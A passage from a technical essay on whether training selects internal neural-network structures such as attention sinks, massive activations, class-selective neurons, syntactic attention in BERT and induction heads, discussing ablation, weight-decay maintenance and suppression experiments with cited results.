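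Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, attribute outliers in image models to long training with AdamW. They compared three image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found larger outliers in the more extensively trained ones. The encoders also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the optimiser's effect. Switching to Muon after the original AdamW training helped little, which suggests that the optimiser has to be changed early to prevent outliers.

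Changing Adam's settings can also shrink massive activations without eliminating them. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues raised $\beta_2$, which controls how slowly Adam's running average of squared gradients decays, from 0.95 to 0.999, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,855. But perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.7, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 20.9%, so the change may simply have made training less successful.

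### Whether massive activations cause sinks

Experiments on trained models have given conflicting results about whether sinks depend on massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues concluded that massive activations drive sinks after they stopped the first layer's MLP in LLaMA3 8B from writing to the first token. This eliminated the massive activations, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero.

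*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) repeated the test in three models. At every layer, Li set the three entries of the stream with the largest activations either to zero or to their median.

| Model | First-token attention, before | First-token attention, after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
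| Pythia-410M | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

The intervention severely damaged all three models, but the sink vanished only in Llama-3-8B. Fixing three random entries raised the loss by at most 0.18. Li used only eight texts, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to sampling. GPT-2 and Pythia-410M were severely damaged with their sinks intact, which is a reason not to infer a sink's importance from the damage.

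Retraining gives a different result even for LLaMA-style models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter model from scratch after each change to its normalisation.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each attention or MLP layer (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
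| As above, but before attention only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Normalising a layer's output before it is added to the residual stream prevents the layer from adding enormous values. Attention sinks still formed in models with this change, and the models performed no worse. Owen and colleagues had already found that sinks still form in a billion-parameter LLaMA-style model when a bounded function replaces normalisation. When they also kept the spread of the weights near a target during training, the largest activation fell from 1,416 in the standard model to 45, while average accuracy was the same at 50.3%.

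These results are compatible. In the trained LLaMA3 8B, some heads' queries match a key made from massive activations, so the sinks fail without those activations. A model that never has massive activations can learn to recognise the first token in another way. During training, sinks may even help cause massive activations by concentrating the gradients that then enlarge them.

The two kinds of removal also have very different effects on loss. Li's intervention raised it by between 4.5 and 10.9 nats, while the model trained with normalisation before and after each layer had a loss about 0.03 nats lower than the standard one. The damage from removing the activations in a finished model mostly reflects how closely its other weights have adjusted to them, much as the proteins can't separate once oily patches have built up between them.

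The usual strength of the mark may not be ideal for a finished model. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, weakened the sinks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some of the entries that normalisation amplifies most. The model's scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that the model does not need the mark at full strength.

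### Which parts look selected

Training most plausibly selected attention sinks because they send surplus attention somewhere harmless. Sinks formed under every normalisation scheme that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried, even when they replaced the MLPs with single matrices or with more attention layers. But sinks nearly vanished when a gate could switch heads off in response to the text, and mostly remained when the gate was fixed. This is close to the counterfactual test for selection, because the structure largely fails to form when something else fills its role. It is still unclear whether the main benefit is limiting mixing between tokens, ignoring distant text or something else.

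The architecture does more to explain why the sink is usually the first token. Only the first token is visible from every position and isolated from all other tokens. The softmax matters just as much because it creates the surplus. Head size also matters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.1% of heads had a sink when each head's vectors had 8 entries, compared with 46.0% when they had 128.

The enormous size of massive activations looks like an artefact of the standard normalisation and of how gradients flow through it, because models trained without such large values perform as well. Under the standard design, though, training could still have selected them because they helped reduce the loss by marking the sink. The backward-pass control counts against this as a full explanation, but the activations may have started growing for this reason before the gradients enlarged them. Testing this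 would require a model in which gradients still accumulate at the first token but the heads don't need a mark to find it.

The case for selection is weakest for outlier features, because changing the optimiser and the normalisation largely removes them without hurting performance. It is harder to say how much Adam contributes to them, because removing the normalisation layers while keeping Adam also shrinks them.

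## Whether continued training selects everything the network relies on

If someone slightly weakened a massive activation while a model that relies on it was still training, the loss would presumably rise and the gradient would push the activation back. Training seems to maintain any component in this way for as long as the network relies on it, whatever first produced it. Even a component that the network co-opted early in training may have been maintained like this for most of the run. This is the strongest objection to the argument that ablation can't reveal selection.

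Natural selection protects the yeast pump's third protein in the same way, however the protein arose. A defender who, like Garson, counts retention as selection could argue that only the selection that maintains a structure matters.

### Building, keeping and rebuilding

The objection runs together three claims about the loss, and each has its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The loss built the component. | Without the gradient that comes through its role, it would not have formed. |
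| The loss keeps it. | If that gradient disappeared now, it would fade as training continued. |
| The loss would rebuild it. | If someone removed it and training resumed, it would return. |

Maintaining pressure is the push from the loss that keeps an existing structure from fading. It can act on a structure that the loss did not produce. In the cancelling pair, whose components add $pz$ and $bz$, shrinking $p$ would at first have reduced the loss. Suppose we train $b$ to −1 with $p$ frozen, as before, and then freeze $b$ and unfreeze $p$. Gradient descent now keeps $p$ at 1. If we set $p$ to zero, the slope of the loss with respect to $p$, $4(p+b)$, is −4, and gradient descent raises $p$ back to 1.

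Training can also produce an ability without preserving it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained transformers on tasks that they could solve either by using examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or by memorising the answers in their weights. In-context learning emerged and then disappeared while the loss continued to fall. There was preliminary evidence that the memorising circuits had displaced it. In a simplified model of this process, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) found that the weight behind in-context learning keeps growing, ever more slowly, unless something like weight decay opposes it, so the ability disappears only if there is some decay.

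Continued training can maintain a structure that it could not rebuild after ablation. In the two-weight network with output $uwx$, if we weaken $u$ slightly, gradient descent restores the output. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if we set both to zero, both gradients are zero and training never restores the output.

### What pushes a weakened component back

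With $u$ frozen at 1, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-w)^2$ and its slope is $-(1-w)$. At $w=1$ the slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the weight. If we cut $w$ to 0.9, the slope becomes −0.1 and gradient descent moves the weight back toward 1. More generally, moving a weight a small distance $\delta$ from a minimum raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}H\delta^2$ and produces a restoring slope of size $H\delta$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss. The loss therefore resists the component's removal, but without weight decay or noise, the component would persist even if the loss disappeared, because nothing else would move its weight.

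Weight decay gives the loss something to oppose. With decay $\lambda$, plain gradient descent settles where the two pushes balance:

$$1-w = \lambda w, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight settles at 0.990, where the loss pushes it up as much as the decay pushes it down. The weight would now shrink if the loss stopped acting on it.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, apply the same reasoning to whole circuits. They studied networks that first memorise their training examples and much later learn a general solution. In their account, weight decay favours whichever circuit produces confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising a few examples takes only small weights, so they predicted that a network would lose its general solution if they continued training it on a small enough dataset. The network did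 lose it, and its accuracy on new examples collapsed. So the general circuit had lasted only while the training data favoured it.

The gradient can reduce the loss by changing any trainable weight, so it need not fully restore the weakened component, as the objection assumes. Suppose both weights of the cancelling pair can change, and training has settled at $p = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, where the network still relies on the first component. If we set $p$ to zero and resume training, the loss has the same slope in both weights, so they rise by the same amount and settle at 0.25 and −0.25. The loss is back to zero, but the first component has recovered only half its strength because the other has shrunk to match it. Weight decay can also shrink both without raising the loss, so minimizing the loss does not preserve this component.

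### How long an unsupported weight lasts

A component's survival might seem to show that the loss has kept it, since weight decay should have removed it otherwise. How good this evidence is depends on how much decay would have removed. As Wang and Aitchison (2024) write the AdamW update in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, each step multiplies a weight by $1-\alpha_t\lambda$, where $\alpha_t$ is the current learning rate, before adding the gradient's contribution. Over $T$ steps, a weight that receives no gradient keeps the fraction

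$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\alpha_t\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\Big).$$

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the learning rates for the Pythia models. Over each run of 143,000 steps, the learning rate rose to its peak in the first 1% and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak, so it averaged about 0.55 of the peak. For Pythia-410M the peak was 0.0003, and the learning rates sum to about 143,000 × 0.55 × 0.0003 = 23.6. With Pythia's weight decay of 0.01, the surviving fraction is $e^{-0.236}$, or 79%. The last column shows the fraction that would survive if the decay were ten times stronger.

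| Pythia model | Peak learning rate | Left with decay of 0.01 | Left with decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.001 | 46% | 0.04% |
| 160M | 0.0006 | 62% | 0.9% |
| 410M and 1B | 0.0003 | 79% | 9% |
| 1.4B | 0.0002 | 85% | 21% |
| 2.8B | 0.00016 | 88% | 28% |
| 6.9B and 12B | 0.00012 | 91% | 39% |

These figures cover a whole training run. If the loss stopped maintaining a weight in Pythia-410M halfway through, the weight would still keep about 94% of its size, because the learning rate is lower in the second half. A weight that is nearly intact at the end is therefore weak evidence that the loss maintained it.

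A weight's survival is more informative after longer training with stronger weight decay. The main training stage of OLMo 2 7B had a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and lasted about 930,000 steps, based on the batch size and token count in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025). At a decay of 0.1, an unsupported weight would shrink to less than one ten-millionth of its original size. But OLMo 2 applies no decay to its embeddings, so an unused embedding entry could last indefinitely.

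Even then, the overall size of a group of weights is a poor guide to upkeep, because noise can maintain it. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) analyses weights whose updates are random in direction. Under AdamW, these updates increase the weights' size as fast as decay reduces it once a typical entry has a size of about $\sqrt{\alpha/2\lambda}$. For a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.0003 and a decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, this is 0.039, nearly twice the 0.02 spread of OLMo 2's initial weights. A group of weights can therefore keep its size while noise replaces its original pattern. A researcher looking for signs of upkeep should check whether the pattern has lasted.

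### The life cycle of a massive activation

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tried to measure maintaining pressure directly. They trained a 51-million-parameter transformer for 40,000 steps and also analysed released checkpoints of Pythia models. They call each entry of the residual stream a channel. Particular rows of the attention and MLP output matrices write to each channel, and together these rows form a list of weights $w$ with gradient $g_w$. The maintaining force on the channel is

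$$G = -\frac{\langle w, g_w\rangle}{\|w\|^2},$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A positive $G$ means that a gradient step would lengthen $w$. For example, if $w = (3, 4)$ and $g_w = (-0.03, -0.04)$, then $G = 0.25/25 = 0.01$. Under plain gradient descent, this is just enough to balance a decay of 0.01. The channel's weights grow if $G$ exceeds the decay and shrink if it falls below.

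In Pythia-410M, the force on the large channels was about 0.0001, a hundredth of what they needed to offset the decay of 0.01. However, Adam greatly enlarges small but steady gradients. When McClendon and colleagues included this rescaling, the force on the large channels as a group rose above 0.01, while the force on randomly chosen channels stayed near zero. Adam's rescaling therefore seems to determine whether training maintains the large channels or lets them decay.

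The same measurement couldn't predict which large channels would survive. Some later lost more than 80% of their magnitude, but their rescaled forces overlapped with those of the survivors. One reason may be that the measurements come from steps 16,000, 32,000 and 48,000 of a 143,000-step run. They also use Wikipedia text instead of the training data, and an approximation of Adam's running averages. The formula is also uninformative when normalisation makes the length of $w$ irrelevant to the output. The gradient is then perpendicular to $w$, so $G$ is exactly zero however much the direction of $w$ lowers the loss. This condition only partly applies to the rows that write to the residual stream.

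Continued training gives the clearest evidence that weight decay opposes growth. McClendon and colleagues resumed training the 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near its peak, with the same data order and either the usual decay of 0.1 or none. Over 8,000 steps without decay, the median size of the activations at the attention sink kept rising. With decay, it fell by 11% under a constant learning rate and by 18% under the normal falling one. The massive activation was noisier, and under a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of declining.

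McClendon and colleagues also varied the decay $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower, with a height roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. With no decay, the activation didn't peak during the experiment. These results are what we would expect if growth stops when decay catches up with the maintaining force. That doesn't explain the later decline, because the weights behind the massive activation kept growing, from a length of 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2 for reasons McClendon and colleagues don't know.

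The channels that carry massive activations differ between runs. In three Pythia-410M runs with different seeds, the three largest were 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, the final top three were already the three largest by about step 4,000. Which channels grow large therefore seems to depend on chance, but after that early stage the loss could have maintained channel 357's large activations for almost the whole run.

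To test whether training would rebuild the massive activation, McClendon and colleagues zeroed all the rows that write to its channel in the 51-million-parameter model and resumed training for 200 to 300 steps. The activation grew back, with or without weight decay. When they instead doubled the rows during the declining phase, training brought the activation back down.

In this second response, training appears to regulate the token's overall size rather than any one channel. When the 16 largest channels were enlarged together, raising the token's total size by the same amount, training removed 71% of the excess, compared with 73% when only the massive activation was enlarged. The comparison covered only enlarged activations, so it's less clear whether the regrowth after zeroing was also a response to overall size.

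### Whether a push that needs Adam counts as selection

The gradient of the loss acts to preserve the large channels, but it is too weak to offset weight decay until Adam amplifies it. One could argue that the optimiser, not the objective, maintains these channels.

The comparison between the raw force and the decay depends on the units of the loss. If we multiplied the loss by 100, the raw force would rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 and match the decay. AdamW would still train the network almost exactly as before, because the gradient magnitudes it divides by would also be 100 times larger. The raw figure therefore shows that plain gradient descent with these settings would let the channels erode, but not that the loss depends only weakly on them.

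Adam also needs an existing gradient to amplify, and there would be no steady gradient if keeping the channel never lowered the loss on any input. So on the counterfactual definition, an amplified update counts as selection for upkeep, and the optimiser is one of the conditions under which that selection happens. But, as with any Adam step, the size of the update is a poor measure of how much the channel helps.

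Adam is an exception because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can reverse the effect on a group of weights. Suppose $w = (1, 1)$. The first weight has a steady gradient of −0.001, and the second has a noisy gradient that averages 0.01 and has a typical size of 0.1. The raw force is −0.0045, so plain gradient descent would shorten $w$. After rescaling, the gradients become about −1 and 0.1, and the force is +0.45, so Adam would lengthen $w$. Crediting the loss with keeping these weights would be misleading, so researchers should check the sign of the raw force as well as the size of the rescaled one.

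The optimiser also affects how many components survive. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on modular addition, using Adam with the older form of weight decay that Loshchilov and Hutter criticised. Neurons with small gradients lost most of their influence, leaving the equivalent of about 154 working neurons out of 256. When the researchers gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, the figure rose to 254, although the network still did the addition in the same way. Changing only the decay, to suit each neuron's gradient, had the same effect.

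They found a similar pattern in a 30-million-parameter language model. With the older form of weight decay, 24% of its MLP neurons ended up nearly unused, compared with 1.3% when they balanced the decay for each neuron and 0.9% under AdamW. Many of the neurons that the older method discarded could presumably have been useful. Whether a neuron survives training therefore doesn't show how useful it was for reducing the loss.

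### What comes back after removal

Other experiments have removed or disrupted parts of language models and then resumed training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences in which a random name replaced the correct recipient. The name mover heads lost their ability to copy the right name. After a few passes through correct sentences, the model regained its original mechanisms. The heads were damaged but still present, so restoring them may have required much smaller changes than forming them did.

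Retraining can restore an ability in other components after the original ones are removed. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned neurons that represented a concept used to label names in text, then retrained the model. Other neurons came to represent the concept, including many in the early and middle layers. Performance also recovered fully, though more slowly, when the same number of random neurons were pruned instead. Recovery shows that the loss supports the ability, but it doesn't show that the loss had selected the removed neurons.

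Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, trained new models from scratch with the residual stream split into a part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model makes its predictions. If massive activations arise only because one stream has to do both jobs, they shouldn't appear in the protected part. Yet unusually large values appeared there too, at the first token and in a different channel from the standard model's. In models with 290 million parameters, the largest channel was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 in the standard model.

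Vemula concludes that models need these activations, but a model in the same experiment that normalised its queries and keys weakens that conclusion. Its largest channel was 6.8 times the median but no longer concentrated on the first token. All the 290-million-parameter models had similar perplexity, between 55.4 and 57.7. Recurrence in a new architecture makes it more likely that the loss favours a structure under those conditions, but models can evidently do without these activations.

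### What the objection establishes

The objection is right that a network's reliance on a component can be evidence that continued training maintains it, but this inference depends on three conditions. First, the inputs used to measure ablation damage must resemble those in the current stage of training, because training can't maintain an ability that is never used on the training data. Second, training must continue long enough, with enough decay or noise, for a component it doesn't maintain to fade. Third, it must not be easier for the rest of the network to compensate for the component's decline than for training to maintain the component. These conditions plausibly hold for a component that affects predictions on ordinary text throughout a long training run.

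Training that maintains a co-opted component can also reshape it, so maintaining a component and building it are not always separate processes. But if training only preserves the component's existing form, the component persists because of the loss and may have acquired that form for some other reason.

If training restores a component in a mature network, that doesn't show how the component originated either, because the other weights have already adjusted to it. In the cancelling pair, the loss restores $p$ only because $b$ has become −1. To find out whether the loss would have built a component, researchers have to intervene before the rest of the network depends on it.

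## Suppressing a structure during training

If researchers prevent a component from forming, the other weights can adjust to its absence from the start of training, and any shortfall in final performance shows how much the network needed to develop it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that ablating single neurons can't show this, because it only shows the effect of removing a neuron from a network that trained with it.

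The cancelling pair shows how far the two results can differ. After ordinary training, the weights settle at $p = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, and zeroing the first component raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. If we hold $p$ at zero throughout training, $b$ has nothing to cancel and stays at zero, so the network reaches a loss of 0 without the first component.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

The usual way to suppress a structure is to add a term to the training loss:

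$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta).$$

Here $R$ measures how much of the structure the network contains, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A negative $\lambda$ encourages the structure. Because gradient descent needs a slope to follow, $R$ has to change smoothly with the weights. The researcher trains one network with the penalty and one without, then compares their performance on the task alone:

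$$\text{cost of suppression} = L_{\text{task}}(\theta_\lambda) - L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0).$$

A penalty discourages the structure without forbidding it. Training tends to settle where removing a little more of the structure would raise the task loss by as much as it would lower the penalty. If the structure is very useful, a weak penalty may leave most of it in place. A small rise in task loss is therefore little evidence that the network can do without the structure, unless the researcher also checks that it is gone. For this reason, most studies try several penalty strengths.

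### Class-selective neurons

A neuron in an image classifier is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. Such neurons are easy to interpret, and researchers have often used them to explain what a network is doing. Ablation gave conflicting evidence about their importance. Morcos and colleagues found that networks with more selective neurons generalised no better, and sometimes worse. Amjad and others also found no benefit from selectivity when they ablated single neurons, but selectivity appeared to help when they removed many neurons together.

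Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested selectivity by penalising it during training. They treated each feature map as one unit and defined its selectivity index as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has an index of 4/8 = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

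They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with more units didn't dominate, and added the result $\mu_{SI}$ to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective in order to name a class.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, an ordinary network had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.57% of new images correctly. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Only stronger penalties made accuracy worse than in the ordinary network. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes, the penalty cut selectivity about 2.5-fold without reducing accuracy, and about 20-fold with a loss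 of around 2% in accuracy. Each setting was repeated with 20 random seeds, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at every strength tested, down to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. Ordinary training thus produced more selectivity than was best for classifying new images.

These results raise the question of why networks develop selective neurons at all. To look for an answer early in training, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023) trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on the full ImageNet collection and measured selectivity after every epoch, or pass through the training images. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

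Ablation at different epochs gave a first hint that the early selectivity mattered. Removing the most selective units in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. But at every epoch, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones, so ablation alone would have given a researcher little reason to single out the selective units.

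Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty, $\alpha = -20$, to the early and middle layers. A network penalized from the start performed significantly worse than an ordinary one and did not catch up within 60 epochs. Delaying the penalty until epoch 5 let the network do almost as well as an ordinary one, and delaying it by only one epoch was nearly as good. They concluded that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestigial, left over from a brief period when the network depended on them.

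There is good evidence that the network doesn't need this selectivity later in training, but the evidence that it needs it early is weaker. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty after the first four epochs, the network recovered its lost accuracy by about epoch 20, so it can evidently learn well without the early burst of selectivity. The penalty was also very large. Selectivity in these layers normally settles at around 0.3, and at that level the penalty adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the 6.9 nats from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. A penalty this large could disrupt a new network in ways that have little to do with selectivity.

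Applying a milder penalty from the start of training, with $\alpha = -1$, made little difference in ResNet-50. This is consistent with the earlier finding that networks can do without some of their selectivity, although the milder penalty may have left much of the early burst intact.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Unlike class selectivity, the grammatical attention heads in BERT did not turn out to be largely dispensable. Pruning these heads had suggested that they mattered, but differences between separately trained models had not, a contrast Saphra illustrated with the example of the prinia's egg. Chen and colleagues called the heads' attention pattern syntactic attention structure and tested it by suppressing or encouraging it while training new models.

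They first used a parsing program to mark which words in the training text depend on each other grammatically. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for instance, "ugly" and "nests" are linked, and so are "builds" and "nests". For each linked pair of words $i$ and $j$, they found the largest attention weight in each direction, over every head $h$ in every layer $l$:

$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h,l} A^{(h,l)}_{ij} + \max_{h,l} A^{(h,l)}_{ji}.$$

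If the strongest attention is 0.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, the pair's score is 0.9. The penalty is the sum of these scores over all linked pairs, multiplied by $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j),$$

where $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden words and $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$.

They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. The figures below are averages over three seeds.

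| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training raised the loss by 0.25 nats at 100,000 steps and 0.21 at 300,000, and the models did worse on grammar at both points. Models with extra syntactic attention had an even higher loss but handled grammar as well as ordinary models, so a higher loss alone doesn't explain the poor grammar. On a set of general language tasks, the suppressed models had almost caught up by 300,000 steps, scoring 0.73 against 0.74 for ordinary models. They had apparently learned other ways to do most tasks, but not to handle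 difficult grammar.

It is harder to say what training selected the pattern for. In ordinary models, the pattern appeared abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, just as the loss fell steeply, and grammar improved slightly later. Training may therefore have favoured attention to grammatical neighbours because it helped to predict hidden words, and more complex grammatical abilities may have built on it afterwards. If so, training selected the pattern for predicting hidden words and later co-opted it for the more complex abilities, even though the model needs it for both.

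The pattern also competes with another way of predicting words. In the suppressed models, the loss began to fall early, at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues found signs that these models were using words from further away instead of grammatical neighbours. This suggested that briefly delaying syntactic attention might let the model learn both methods. When they suppressed syntactic attention for the first 3,000 steps and then removed the penalty, it appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. The loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower than in ordinary models, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

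The effect depended heavily on when the penalty was lifted. Keeping it on well past the 6,000-step transition prevented the sudden rise in syntactic attention, and lifting it during the transition produced the worst models. A researcher who tried only one schedule could have concluded that early suppression was helpful, harmless or permanently damaging.

### Clamping induction heads

Ablating all of a model's induction heads at once can give a very different impression from ablating them one at a time. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in trained language models that were predicting artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. The models clearly relied on induction heads as a group, but this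 doesn't show how many of them a model needs to develop.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a much smaller transformer, with two layers of eight heads each. Each input showed two handwritten characters with labels, then a new copy of one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the model couldn't memorise them and had to find the matching character and copy its label.

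Clamping, an alternative to adding a penalty, fixes chosen activations at set values throughout training while gradients flow through the rest of the network. A researcher can clamp a head's output to zero to remove it, or clamp its attention to a perfect pattern to give the network a component it would otherwise have to learn. Clamping the output to zero also avoids most of the problems with choosing a replacement value, because later layers train with that zero throughout.

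After ordinary training, the model was right 99.99% of the time, and several second-layer heads had become induction heads. Ablating any one of them barely affected accuracy, except for the strongest, head 3, whose removal lowered it by about 1%. Accuracy was about 98% when only head 3 was kept in the second layer, and also when all the others were kept without it. Singh and colleagues then trained new models with only one working head in the second layer. Whichever head they kept, the model eventually did as well as the full one but took longer to learn, so the extra heads had sped up training.

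The heads also developed in a different order when each was trained alone. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model, but the third slowest by itself. Its development in the full model probably depended on what other heads were already doing, so a suppressed run can't be treated as the ordinary run with one part missing.

Clamping to a perfect pattern shows why this dependence arises. Induction requires a first-layer head to mark each token with the one before it, a second-layer head to find the match, and some way to copy the label to the output. In ordinary training, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. When Singh and colleagues supplied everything needed to find the match, the model learned smoothly to copy labels, without the sudden drop. When they supplied only the first-layer marking, the drop still occurred, but after about 75,000 training sequences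 instead of 200,000.

Training can only weakly favour a head that finds matches until the model can copy what the head finds. The two-weight network has a similar limitation, since neither weight can grow quickly while both are small.

An alternative to clamping activations is to copy the weights of a finished first layer into a new model and freeze them. Singh and colleagues found that the second layer learned much faster when the frozen weights came from a model with the same starting weights. Models with different seeds write the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so the new second layer has to learn where to read it. Freezing weights therefore tests both what the first layer does and how well its outputs suit the second layer. Clamping activations mostly avoids this problem, but researchers must know what a perfect pattern would be, which is much easier in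 a two-layer model than in a large one.

### What else the penalty changes

A penalty can harm a network through side effects unrelated to the structure it targets. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that mixing the internal states of different training examples delayed the network's move from memorising to a general solution. The paper warns that the mixing might also have altered gradient flow or disturbed AdamW's running averages, so it calls its evidence "interventional" rather than causal.

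The disturbance to the optimiser could be large. Suppose a weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 from the task, and a penalty adds a fluctuating gradient that averages zero and has a typical size of 0.01. Adam's divisor then grows about tenfold, so the penalty slows the weight's learning to about a tenth of the distance per step. The BERT models used AdamW, so this could have affected them. Leavitt and Morcos used gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't rescale each weight's step in this way.

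Leavitt and Morcos noticed that encouraging selectivity in one network left many units permanently inactive, a side effect that could have explained its poor accuracy. When they switched to an activation function that prevents this, accuracy still collapsed. In ResNet-50, both suppressing and encouraging selectivity made the network predict a few classes too often in the first epochs. Ranadive and colleagues took this as a sign that any interference with selectivity disrupts learning, but the penalty itself could equally be the cause.

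Chen and colleagues guarded against side effects mainly by aiming the penalty narrowly at attention between grammatically linked words. They also found that when they shifted the onset of syntactic attention, the improvement in grammar still followed it. This makes an unrelated side effect less likely, though they accept that the cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. A stronger control would penalise attention between random pairs of words at similar distances. If that harmed grammar just as much, the grammatical links themselves could hardly be the cause.

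### Structures that return in another form

Training may also reduce a penalty without removing what the penalty was meant to remove. Suppose the two-weight network, whose output is $uwx$, is trained with a penalty on $w^2$. Changing the weights from $w = 1$ and $u = 1$ to $w = 0.1$ and $u = 10$ cuts the penalty a hundredfold and leaves every output the same.

Class selectivity could survive in combinations of units. Suppose one unit responds 3 to cats and 2 to dogs, and another responds 2 to cats and 3 to dogs. Each has a selectivity of 0.2. But if a later layer subtracts two thirds of the second unit's response from the first's, the result is 1.67 for cats and 0 for dogs, which has a selectivity of 1.

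Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty reduced selectivity or merely hid it. First, they compared networks using a measure that ignores rotations and similar rearrangements of a layer's activations. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other. Second, they searched each layer for the rotation that would reveal the most selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty did not merely hide the selectivity. However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. The networks can generally function with less selectivity, but those layers may still need it in some form.

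The BERT penalty uses the largest attention weight anywhere in the model, so moving the pattern to a different head doesn't reduce it. Spreading the same attention thinly over many heads would reduce it, and several weak heads might together perform the same function as one strong head. In the induction-head work, by contrast, the researchers wanted the function to move. It moved to whichever head remained, which showed that no particular head was necessary.

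### Needing a structure and having selected it

Even a perfect suppression experiment shows only whether the network can do as well without a structure. The loss may still have built the structure in the ordinary run. Suppose two components add $a$ and $b$ to an output that should be 1, so that

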